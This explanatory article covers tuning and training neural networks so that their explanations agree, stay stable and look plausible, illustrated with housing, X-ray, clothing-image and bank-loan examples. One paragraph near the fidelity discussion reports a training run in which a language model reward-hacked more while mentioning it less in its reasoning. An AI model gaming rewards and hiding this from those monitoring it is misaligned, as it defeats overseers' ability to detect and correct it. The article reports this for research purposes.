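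$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i,k}\big|E[i,j]-E[k,j]\big|,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{Var}_i\,E[i,j],\qquad \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<k}\rho(E_i,E_k).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Good agreement means low values of the differences and variances, and a high rank correlation. Suppose three methods give the bank's network these averages, in percentage points of risk:

| Input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP |
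|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Debt ratio | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Late payments | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest differences for credit score and debt ratio are 2 each, which sum to 4, and the variances sum to 1.33. KernelSHAP ranks the top two inputs in the opposite order from the other methods, so its rank correlation with each of them is 0.9. The mean correlation over the three pairs is 0.93.

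The differences and variances depend on how much the predictions vary. If another network's attributions were all half as large, the differences would sum to 2 and the variances to 0.33, although the methods' rankings of the inputs would differ just as much. A network that gives everybody the same prediction scores zero, the best possible value, on both measures. Rank correlation avoids this problem but ignores the size of attributions, so swapping two inputs next to each other in the ranking lowers it by the same amount whether their attributions are nearly equal or far apart.

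### The housing experiment

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein used rank correlation to tune networks that predict Californian house values from eight inputs, such as the house's age and latitude. Each network had four hidden layers. They tuned the width of the first layer (4 to 1,024 neurons), the number of passes through the training data (16 to 2,048), the batch size, learning rate, optimiser, activation function and dropout rate (the share of neurons switched off at random during training).

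The search, a form of Bayesian optimisation, began with 20 configurations spread over this space, was limited to 60 evaluations, and averaged two measurements of each configuration. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein ran it with three objectives: the error alone, an equally weighted sum of error and agreement, and a desirability function. Error means mean squared error, with house values in units of $100,000.

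| | Error only | Weighted sum | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, validation | 0.524 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Agreement, test | 0.826 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Error, validation | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| Error, test | 0.266 | 0.359 | 0.346 |

On test data, the two networks tuned for agreement had mean squared errors 35% and 30% higher than the network tuned for error alone, although the increase had looked small on validation data. Their typical (root-mean-square) errors were about $60,000 and $59,000, compared with about $52,000 for the network tuned for error alone.

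The cause is unclear, and the table describes only one search per objective. The validation errors of the two agreement-tuned networks were 0.073 and 0.079 lower than their test errors. Schneider and colleagues call such a gap "meta-overfitting" and explain that it does not prove overtuning. Proof would require the test errors of earlier candidates, which the housing results do not include. Still, the test results contradict the impression that agreement came with no loss of accuracy.

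The search budget also appears to have been small. The weighted search minimised the error minus the agreement, and its best network scored 0.286 − 0.984 = −0.698. The network from the desirability search scored −0.717 by the same formula, so the weighted search missed a better network.

Network size had no clear link to agreement in the chosen settings. The first layer had 256 neurons in the error-only network, 1,024 in the weighted one and 32 in the desirability one. Training length differed more consistently, with 512 passes through the data for the error-only network and 64 and 128 for the other two.

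### Desirability functions

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein added the desirability function because agreement starts to dominate a weighted sum once the errors become small. The function rescales each objective so that 0 means unacceptable and 1 means as good as anyone needs. For an error $e$ and an agreement $a$, their limits give

$$d_{\text{error}}=\left(\frac{0.7-e}{0.7-0.1}\right)^{s},\qquad d_{\text{agreement}}=\left(\frac{a-0.5}{1-0.5}\right)^{s}.$$

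An error below 0.1 scores 1, and an error above 0.7 or an agreement below 0.5 scores 0. The exponent $s$ controls the shape of the score between the limits. Here $s=1$, which gives a straight line, while a larger $s$ would require values closer to the ideal for the same score. The search maximises the geometric mean of the two scores, $D=\sqrt{d_{\text{error}}\,d_{\text{agreement}}}$.

For the error-only network, the validation figures give $d_{\text{error}}=0.718$ and $d_{\text{agreement}}=0.048$, so $D=0.19$. The same calculation for all three networks gives:

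| | Error only | Weighted sum | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ from validation figures | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| $D$ from test figures | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The desirability-tuned network's lead over the error-only network shrinks from 0.65 on validation data to 0.07 on test data, mostly because the error-only network's agreement rises from barely above the limit of 0.5 to well above it.

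A geometric mean is zero whenever either part is zero, so good explanations cannot make up for an unacceptable error. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, but the result is very sensitive near a limit. If the lower limit for agreement had been 0.53 instead of 0.50, the error-only network would have scored zero on validation data.

### Why a linear model agrees perfectly

The three methods in the housing experiment give identical attributions for any linear model, however badly it fits. Take

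$$f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$$

and let every method use the same reference input $x'$. The slope in input $j$ is always $w_j$, so integrated gradients attribute $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$ to it. In the Shapley formula, switching input $j$ from its reference value to its actual value changes the prediction by $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$ whatever the other inputs are, so the average over all orders is the same number.

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the case and the reference. At each neuron, it divides the change in output by the change in input and uses this ratio in place of the slope in ordinary backpropagation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a one-step approximation of integrated gradients. In a linear model, each ratio equals the slope, and the attribution is again $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$. *Explaining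 Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) states the equivalence for a reference of zero, as used in the housing experiment.

KernelSHAP normally only approximates Shapley values, but for a linear model its regression can recover them exactly. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compared KernelSHAP's values for a logistic regression, in log-odds, with those from the exact formula. The two differed by less than 0.000005.

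Suppose the bank's model were $0.10+0.06u+0.10v$, where $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to 1 as debt ratio and credit score move from the reference applicant's values to the riskier applicant's. All three methods would attribute 6 points to debt ratio and 10 to credit score. If the model were instead $0.30-0.06u-0.10v$, it would wrongly rate the riskier applicant as safer. The methods would attribute −6 and −10 points and still agree perfectly. None of the three agreement measures uses data on who defaulted, so none can detect the mistake. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore treats perfect agreement on a linear model as a test of the code, not as a finding.

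Some curved models have the same property. If a model adds up one curve per input, integrated gradients and Shapley values for each input both equal the change along that input's curve. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement among a broad family of attribution methods to two sources: interactions and statistical dependence between inputs. An agreement score can therefore favour models without interactions, even when the interactions are real and useful.

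Herbinger and colleagues reduce disagreement without changing the model by splitting the cases into regions where interactions are weak and explaining each region separately. In their example, $f=3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$, where $x_2$ is either +1 or −1. Over all cases, a method that ignores interactions gives $x_1$ an effect of zero, and one that counts them fully gives $3x_1x_2$. Among cases with $x_2=1$, both give $3x_1$. Similarly, the bank could explain its decisions separately for applicants with high and low credit scores, and keep a model that treats debt differently in the two groups.

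The housing data fit the suspicion that simple, inaccurate models easily reach high agreement. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein also evaluated 100 untuned configurations spread over the search space. Among the 94 with an error of at most 3, all those with an error above 0.5 had an agreement of at least 0.75. The most accurate network, with an error of about 0.2, had an agreement of about 0.35. They did not measure how close the networks were to linear, so it remains a guess that simplicity explains the high agreement.

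They warn that agreement is not evidence that the explanations are correct, just as a linear model can have readable coefficients and still fit badly. They also suggest, but have not tested, that networks with high agreement and reasonable accuracy may cope better with unfamiliar data, because such networks may use inputs in simpler ways. The higher test errors are not encouraging, although the test houses come from the same dataset as the training houses and so are not unfamiliar data.

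### Networks trained to agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) measured linearity in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. Instead of searching over hyperparameters, they added a penalty to the training loss for disagreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. One of their three datasets was a two-class version of the California housing data.

On that dataset, both methods put 96% of input pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement also rose between methods that were not used in training. It went from 56% to 79% for LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a case. Accuracy fell as the penalty grew, but the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

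To test for linearity, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew planes through three random data points and fitted a linear function to the network's output on each plane. The fit improved as the penalty grew, so training for agreement made the networks more linear. They then made other networks similarly linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, but agreement barely changed.

The choice of methods may explain why this seems to contradict the argument about linear models. The plain gradient of a linear model is $w_j$, while integrated gradients give $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$, where $x'$ is the reference input. For the model $0.10+0.06u+0.10v$ and an applicant with debt ratio $u=1$ and credit score $v=0.2$, the gradient ranks credit score first (0.10 against 0.06), and integrated gradients with a reference of zero rank debt ratio first (0.06 against 0.02). Linearity guarantees agreement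 only between methods that multiply each weight by the feature's distance from the same reference, as all three methods in the housing experiment do.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether training for agreement had made the explanations useless. They added random inputs with no predictive value and counted how often an explanation method ranked one of them among the five most important. For LIME on a dataset of electricity prices, this happened 11.8% of the time with normal training and 9.1% with the penalty. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to below 1%. This is the best evidence for agreement as a goal, since it shows that training for agreement can preserve or even improve the explanations' ability to separate useful inputs from useless ones. The test did not check whether the networks used the useful inputs sensibly.

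### Lucky explanation scores

In the housing experiment, the error-only network had an agreement of 0.524 on validation data and 0.826 on test data, although its error hardly changed. When agreement can differ by 0.30 between two samples from the same dataset, a search can easily select a network that scored well by chance.

Suppose 60 candidates are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed noise. The highest score will be about 2.3 standard deviations too high. If each candidate has a true agreement of 0.80 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured agreement will be about 0.92. Measuring every candidate twice and averaging the results, as Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein did, lowers this to about 0.88 if the two measurements have independent noise. With a grid of 625 combinations, the highest score would be about 3.1 standard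 deviations too high.

The candidates in the housing search differed in quality, so this calculation illustrates a risk rather than describing that search. The agreement scores also stayed high on test data. With eight inputs and three methods, the score is 0.984 when one method swaps two neighbouring inputs and the rankings otherwise match, so these networks were almost as close to perfect agreement as possible.

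Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein's method of averaging attributions may add to the noise. They seem to keep the signs, since they report that DeepLIFT gave latitude a strong negative value in the error-only network while the other two methods gave it a strong positive one. They also rescale every input to average zero in the training data, and use zero as the reference. In a linear model, an input's average attribution would then be its weight times its average value, which is close to zero in any large random sample. The ranking of inputs would mostly reflect chance variation in the sample, though all three methods would still agree on it because they would use the same sample. In a nonlinear network, small differences between the methods could easily reorder averages so close to zero. Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling out.

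Random sampling inside KernelSHAP is another source of noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the calculation for the same model and the same cases. For one neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On German Credit, the input that ranked highest on average came first in about 96–97% of runs. How unstable the attributions looked also depended on the measure. On Give Me Some Credit, the distance between two runs' attributions almost never exceeded the paper's threshold, but the change in the top three inputs exceeded its threshold in 10–65% of comparisons. A tiny change can reorder inputs that have similar attributions.

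Before the search, the bank could train one configuration, score its explanations on several random samples of applicants, and treat differences between candidates as ties if they are smaller than the spread in those scores. It could also draw a new validation split for each candidate. Schneider and colleagues cite Lévesque (2018), who tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that new splits led to better models, while setting aside an extra dataset for the final choice led to worse ones. Lévesque measured classification error, so the result may not apply to explanation scores.

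### Tuning for stability

Bobek, Mozolewski and Nalepa (2021), in *Explanation-driven model stacking*, made an early attempt to optimise the stability of explanations. They trained five classifiers and combined them into a weighted average, or "stack". A Bayesian search then chose the weights by minimising

$$L=\frac{A^{\gamma_a}}{S^{\gamma_s}\,C^{\gamma_c}}.$$

$A$ measures how much accuracy the stack loses when its inputs are disturbed, $S$ measures how similar the explanations of similar cases are, and $C$ measures how similar the classifiers' explanations are to one another. The exponents set the importance of each term.

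The data were 200 artificial points in two interlocking half-circles, with a third reserved for testing. Across six searches with different exponents, the stacks were 73–77% accurate. One of the five classifiers, a linear support vector machine, was 82% accurate by itself and had one of the two highest stability scores. Using it alone would have been simpler and more accurate, although Bobek and colleagues conclude that the method does not require a compromise on accuracy. The gap between 77% and 82% is only about three test points, so it is weak evidence about the method in general. Still, it is unsurprising that the search missed the most accurate combination, because $L$ does not include the stack's ordinary accuracy.

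The score $C$ also has a flaw. It multiplies each classifier's explanation by its weight before comparing them:

$$C=\frac{1}{1+\max_{a,b}\lVert w_a\Phi_a-w_b\Phi_b\rVert},$$

where $\Phi_a$ is the explanation of classifier $a$ and the weights sum to 1. Take two classifiers with identical explanations of length 1. With weights of 0.5 each, the distance is 0 and $C=1$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.8 and $C=0.56$, although the explanations still match exactly. The search can therefore improve $C$ simply by making the weights more equal.

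Stability can also mean that a model's explanation stays the same after retraining. Balfaqih and Arief trained models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface, using 5,964 shipments and 47 inputs. They compared SHAP rankings across 20 rounds, each with a new random split of the data. The rank correlation over all inputs was 0.917 for logistic regression and 0.76–0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble. The tree ensembles were more accurate, however (about 87% against 84%).

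The tree models were the most stable when judged on only their five most important inputs. Stability here is the number of inputs that two top-five lists share, divided by the number of distinct inputs across both lists. It averaged 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for a random forest. The trees had looked unstable on the full ranking because many of the 47 inputs barely affect their predictions, and the order of those inputs is close to random. A search would therefore choose the logistic regression if it scored the full ranking, but the boosted trees if it scored only the top five.

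Strongly correlated inputs limit this kind of stability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are collinear, no method can rank all of them, reflect each model faithfully and give the same ranking after every retraining, all at the same time. A search for stable rankings might therefore favour models that leave out one of two correlated inputs, even if the bank wants to keep both.

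### Three X-ray networks

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) shows how much a stability score can depend on the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including normal, tuberculosis and COVID-19. They first trained only the last part of each network, then fine-tuned it by adjusting deeper layers too. They compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

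LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients to highlight regions of an image, but they weight the gradients differently. Overlap is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in at least one. Correlation compares the brightness of the two maps point by point.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
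| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

By overlap, Elangovan and Ting's main measure, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 comes last both times, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal.

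The correlation columns show a larger reversal. ResNet50V2 comes first under both methods, and the LayerCAM order is the reverse of the order by overlap. The two measures respond to different changes. Two unrelated maps that each highlight a random 80% of an image would have an expected overlap of about 0.64/0.96 = 0.67, so a broad map can look stable without showing anything specific. A map that shrinks towards its brightest region has a low overlap with the earlier map, even if that region stays in the same place. A search for stability could select any of the three networks, depending on the method and the measure. Accuracy would not settle the choice, because all three networks had an AUC of at least 0.995.

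High stability is not clearly desirable in this experiment either, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the network. If the attribution map shifts, the network may have learned to rely on the diseased part of the lung. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that their measures do not test clinical correctness.

They recommend reporting stability under at least two attribution methods and penalising networks whose scores differ between methods. The penalty would favour DenseNet201, whose overlap changed by only 1.3%. But a network with an overlap of 0.40 under both methods would receive no penalty, so a search would also have to include the level of stability.

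## When explanations improve and behaviour does not

An explanation score is a proxy for something the bank cannot measure directly, such as whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how this can happen even to a score that was found to track explanation quality in a few existing systems. Developers then build new systems to raise the score, without knowing whether it still tracks quality in those systems. A hyperparameter search speeds this up because it can produce hundreds of candidates and keep only the highest-scoring ones.

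*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that a long tail of very large gaps makes harm more likely. The housing networks tuned for agreement, whose test errors were at least 30% higher, may be an example of the strong form.

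*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that simple methods greatly improved text models' scores on standard explanation measures, sometimes to near the maximum, without making the explanations more faithful in any reasonable sense.

### A penalty for bad explanations

Much of the evidence comes from explanation-guided training, which puts the explanation score into the training of a neural network. The network minimises

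$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}},$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual prediction loss and $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures how far the network's explanations are from the desired ones. The weight $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, so somebody has to choose it, and the choice depends heavily on the criterion. Suppose the bank penalises its network for attributing predictions to the branch code and tries four values:

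| $\lambda$ | Attribution on branch code | AUC, validation | AUC, branch codes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.795 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Choosing $\lambda$ by validation AUC gives $\lambda=0$, because the validation applicants come from the same branches and period as the training applicants, so the shortcut works for them too. Choosing it by attribution share gives $\lambda=10$, which ruins the network. Only AUC with shuffled branch codes leads to $\lambda=1$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 removes most of the attribution on the branch code but hardly reduces the network's dependence on it. Shuffling the codes lowers AUC by 0.05 at $\lambda=0.1$, compared with 0.06 at $\lambda=0$.

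In *Right for the Right Reasons*, an early paper on this kind of training, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) warned against choosing $\lambda$ by validation accuracy when the validation data contain the same shortcut. They recommended raising $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about equally large. In their experiments a tenfold mismatch did little damage, but a much larger $\lambda$ made the network no better than random guessing.

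### Three shortcuts and four objectives

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether explanation-guided training changes what a network relies on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise which of ten types of garment each image showed. Each training set had one planted shortcut:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner;
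- a background photograph of a particular kind, so that shirts might mostly appear in front of ships;
- a colour tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, whereas a random shortcut would match in 10%. A further training set had no shortcut. Since the researchers had assembled the images themselves, they knew which pixels belonged to the garment, and they used this mask in four training objectives:

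| Objective | What the network also learns to do |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Recognise the garment in a copy of the image with a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Give all ten types equal probability when the garment is covered |
| Invariance | Keep attributions from falling outside the garment |
| Alignment | Produce an attribution map that resembles the mask |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images the network trains on. Invariance and Alignment act on an attribution map, which the researchers computed from plain gradients. If $a_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total absolute gradient, the Invariance loss is the sum of $a_i$ over all pixels outside the garment.

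The researchers trained networks with five values of $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1, with five random seeds for each value, and compared them with unguided networks. They measured accuracy on two test sets, one with the same shortcut as in training and one with a random shortcut. For each objective, they kept the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut set.

On that set, Invariance and Alignment raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, while training on changed images raised it by up to 4.8, mainly because of Sufficiency. But Invariance and Alignment raised plausibility, measured as the share of attribution inside the garment, by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency raised it only modestly. A search that scored plausibility would therefore have favoured the objectives that improved accuracy less.

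The reported accuracy gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ on the same test images they used to measure the gains. This affects all four objectives, so the comparison between them should hold.

Guidance helped mainly when the shortcut was strong, and produced no notable gain on images without a shortcut, where it had nothing to correct. The sufficiency objective worked best against the coloured square and the strongly matched backgrounds, which disappear when the background is plain. It worked less well against the tint, which also covers the garment. The uncertainty objective rarely improved accuracy, and the gains did not simply add up when the researchers combined all four objectives.

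These results are for ResNet18, a widely used image network that the researchers trained from scratch. A pretrained vision transformer, a newer type of network, led to the same broad conclusions but had less room for improvement.

### When lower accuracy is a good sign

Several networks that improved on the random-shortcut images got worse on images with the training shortcut, which can be a good sign. Suppose the coloured square matches the garment in 95% of the images with the training shortcut. A network that uses only the square is right 95% of the time on those images and 10% of the time when the square is random. A network that uses only the garment might be right 85% of the time on both. Switching from the first network to the second lowers accuracy by 10 points on the training-shortcut images and raises it by 75 points on the random-shortcut images.

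A fall on the familiar test proves nothing by itself, since a network that has become worse at everything would show it too. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut, and subtracted the two accuracies:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{garment}}-A_{\text{shortcut}}.$$

A network that scores 50% on garments alone and 90% on squares alone has $\Phi=-40$ points. The unguided networks trained with squares had a negative $\Phi$ at every shortcut strength. Sufficiency raised $\Phi$ most reliably, again for squares and strongly matched backgrounds. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but it often lowered accuracy on the garment alone too.

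Sufficiency had an advantage in this test because its extra training images also show the garment on a plain background. The random-shortcut test is fairer, and Sufficiency did well there too.

### How an explanation can change more than the model

Dembinsky and colleagues used only plain gradients to guide the training, but explained every network with six methods. The gains in plausibility carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. The gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers part of an image and measures how the output changes.

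A small formula shows how gradients can improve while the model still uses a shortcut. Let $s$ be 1 for applicants from the branch with the troubled loans and 0 for everybody else, and suppose that the bank's network predicts

$$f(s)=0.10+0.30\,(3s^2-2s^3).$$

The slope is $1.8\,s(1-s)$, which is zero at both $s=0$ and $s=1$. Since no applicant has a value in between, a penalty on the gradient for $s$ is already at its minimum. Yet the network predicts a 10% risk for other branches and a 40% risk for the troubled one. Occlusion or SHAP would reveal this 30-point difference, because they switch $s$ from one value to the other.

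This cannot fully explain the experiment. Integrated gradients accumulate the slope between 0 and 1, so they would also reveal the 30 points, but in the experiment they improved along with plain gradients. Another possible reason is that Invariance and Alignment use only relative attributions. Suppose the gradients add up to 1 inside the garment and 3 outside it, so 25% of the attribution is inside. If training raises the sum inside to 9 and leaves the sum outside at 3, the share inside becomes 75%, although the output is as sensitive to the square as before. Larger gradients inside the garment need not give it more influence on the predicted class, because a small change in brightness can move the output sharply without changing that class. Both mechanisms are possible, but it is unclear how much either contributed here.

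Fidelity did not reliably improve either. To measure it, the researchers removed pixels step by step, once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Write $M_i$ and $L_i$ for whether the original prediction survives step $i$ (1 if it does, 0 if not) when the most relevant and the least relevant pixels go first. With $n$ steps, the score is

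$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3,$$

so the early steps have the most weight.

When the square matched the garment in 95% of images, combining all four objectives raised accuracy on random-shortcut images and on garments alone, lowered accuracy on squares alone, and moved the attributions towards the garment. These results suggested success, but fidelity fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations moved further towards the garment than the network's behaviour did, so the maps no longer showed how much the network still depended on the square. The unguided network's explanations could be highly faithful because they highlighted the square.

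Fidelity can fall even when training has not distorted the explanations. With strongly matched backgrounds, Sufficiency made the network more accurate on random-shortcut images and more reliant on the garment. Fidelity still fell under all six methods, although Sufficiency never used an attribution map. A search that maximised fidelity alone would have selected the unguided network.

In an earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used masks of the important image regions during training. This improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but the improvement did not correspond closely to how far the attributions had moved towards the regions that experts had marked. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. The colour tint, for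 example, is a shortcut with no particular location.

Something similar has happened with a language model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on this reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout.

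### Where guidance has worked

Ross and colleagues had much better results with a penalty on gradients. They added a grey square to a random corner of each image in a collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network was 55% accurate on the test images, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. They then added the penalty

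$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of image $n$, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of digit $k$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 for pixels in the square and 0 elsewhere. Accuracy returned to the level without squares.

This may have worked so much better than Invariance for several reasons. The shortcut was present in every training image and lowered accuracy by 41 points, so there was a lot to regain. The penalty also measures the absolute size of the gradients in the square, so larger gradients elsewhere cannot reduce it. Finally, the weights in the newer experiment may have been too small. Dembinsky and colleagues report that the Invariance loss was sometimes up to a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss, and their largest $\lambda$ was 1. They consider this range sufficient because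 small values already changed the explanations and larger ones added little. But that reasoning only concerns the explanations, and a larger $\lambda$ might still have changed the networks' behaviour.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) penalises unwanted attributions throughout a region around each training case, not just at the case itself. This should make it harder for a network to have small gradients at the training cases and large ones nearby. The paper reports less reliance on shortcuts than with earlier methods on all its datasets, with annotations for only 20% of the training examples.

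*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) derives the desired explanation from physics instead of human annotation. Its networks locate the tip of a fatigue crack in an aluminium sheet from measurements of how the surface has moved. The researchers used a known formula for the stress around a crack tip to make two target maps. One marks every point as either high or low stress, and the other fades out gradually. They also made two deliberately misleading targets that highlight corners of the image.

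They trained ten networks for each target, first for 30 passes through the data without guidance and then for 370 with $\lambda=2$. A much larger $\lambda$ made the predictions worse, and a much smaller one had little effect on the explanations. The table shows the averages. "One patch" is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected area as the crack tip, measured on the dataset that differs most from the training data. The deletion score measures fidelity, and lower is better.

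| Target | Validation loss | One patch | Deletion score before guidance | Deletion score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, high or low | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Stress, gradual | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| No guidance | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both stress targets improved the validation loss and the fidelity of the explanations, and the high-or-low target also worked best on the unfamiliar data. These results are the clearest signs that a good target can improve both the explanation and the model. Talies and colleagues selected each network at its lowest validation loss, so the losses are best cases, but they did this for all five groups.

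The gradual target comes from the same physics, did equally well on validation loss and had the best deletion score of all. On the unfamiliar data, however, it did worse than no guidance and worse than either misleading target. The results varied widely between its ten networks, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, but neither the validation loss nor the deletion score showed the problem. The "one patch" measure is also limited because it does not check whether the patch is in the right place.

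An explanation can move far from the task without the network getting worse at it. Networks trained with the misleading targets, which taught them to highlight a corner, still found crack tips about as well as the unguided ones, or slightly better. Talies and colleagues attribute the slight gain to all four targets drawing attention away from the crack path, where the measurements are noisy. Some of the benefit of the stress targets may have the same cause.

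Some researchers object to making plausibility a goal. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) cites an argument by Jacovi and Goldberg that a system built to give plausible explanations may convince users with unfaithful ones. The paper replies that its method changes how the model decides, so it does more than make the explanations look plausible. But the method trains only the last layer of the network, and the paper acknowledges that removing shortcuts would require changes to most or all of the weights.

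### Tests that the search did not use

The bank should judge a tuned model with an explanation method that the search did not optimise and that works differently from the one it did. If the search scored plain gradients, integrated gradients are too similar to be a strong check, so SHAP values or ICE curves are better. If these still show a large effect of the branch code, the search has probably improved the gradients more than the model.

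Behavioural tests are more direct, and the bank can adapt the ones from the image experiments:

| Test on images | Equivalent for the bank |
|---|---|
| Random shortcut | Shuffle the branch codes and measure AUC |
| Shortcut only | Give all applicants the same values except for the branch code, and measure AUC |
| Garment only | Give all applicants the same branch code and measure AUC |

If the model has stopped using the branch code, shuffling the code should hardly change the model's AUC, and its AUC with the branch code alone should be 0.5, no better than chance. As in an ordinary search, the bank needs separate applicants for choosing $\lambda$ and for the final test.

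All three tests require the bank to suspect the branch code already. The experiments with hospital tags on X-rays showed that people easily miss a shortcut they are not looking for. Testing the model on applicants from a later year or from newly opened branches can reveal a problem nobody has suspected, because some shortcuts will no longer work for them. A drop in AUC would not identify the cause, though, and could also come from a change in the economy.

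A test also stops being independent if the bank keeps acting on its results. If the bank rejects twelve models because of their SHAP values and accepts the thirteenth, it has used SHAP to select that model and needs a different way to check it.

When the shortcut is known, changing the data may work better than penalising the explanation. The bank could add copies of its training applicants with random branch codes, much as Sufficiency adds images with a plain background, or leave the branch code out. Neither change removes a shortcut that other inputs also carry, just as a plain background does not remove the tint from the garment.

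## Choosing an explanation among equally accurate models

Another problem is that when inputs carry the same information, models can rely on different ones and still be equally accurate, so a search can often choose the explanation without giving up accuracy. Researchers call a set of models that are about equally accurate on the same data a Rashomon set, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

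### Two versions of the debt ratio

Suppose the bank has two debt ratios for every applicant, one that the applicant states on the form and one that a credit bureau calculates. Scale both so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, call them $s$ and $b$, and let the model be

$$\text{risk}=0.10+w_s\,s+w_b\,b .$$

If the bank moves an amount $\delta$ of weight from $b$ to $s$, each prediction changes by $\delta(s-b)$. When the two ratios have a correlation of $r$, the typical (root-mean-square) change is

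$$\delta\sqrt{2(1-r)} .$$

With a correlation of 0.98, this is only $0.2\,\delta$. The table compares four models, with weights in percentage points of risk.

| Model | Weight on stated ratio | Weight on bureau ratio | Typical change in predictions from top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ratio only | 6 | 0 | 0 |
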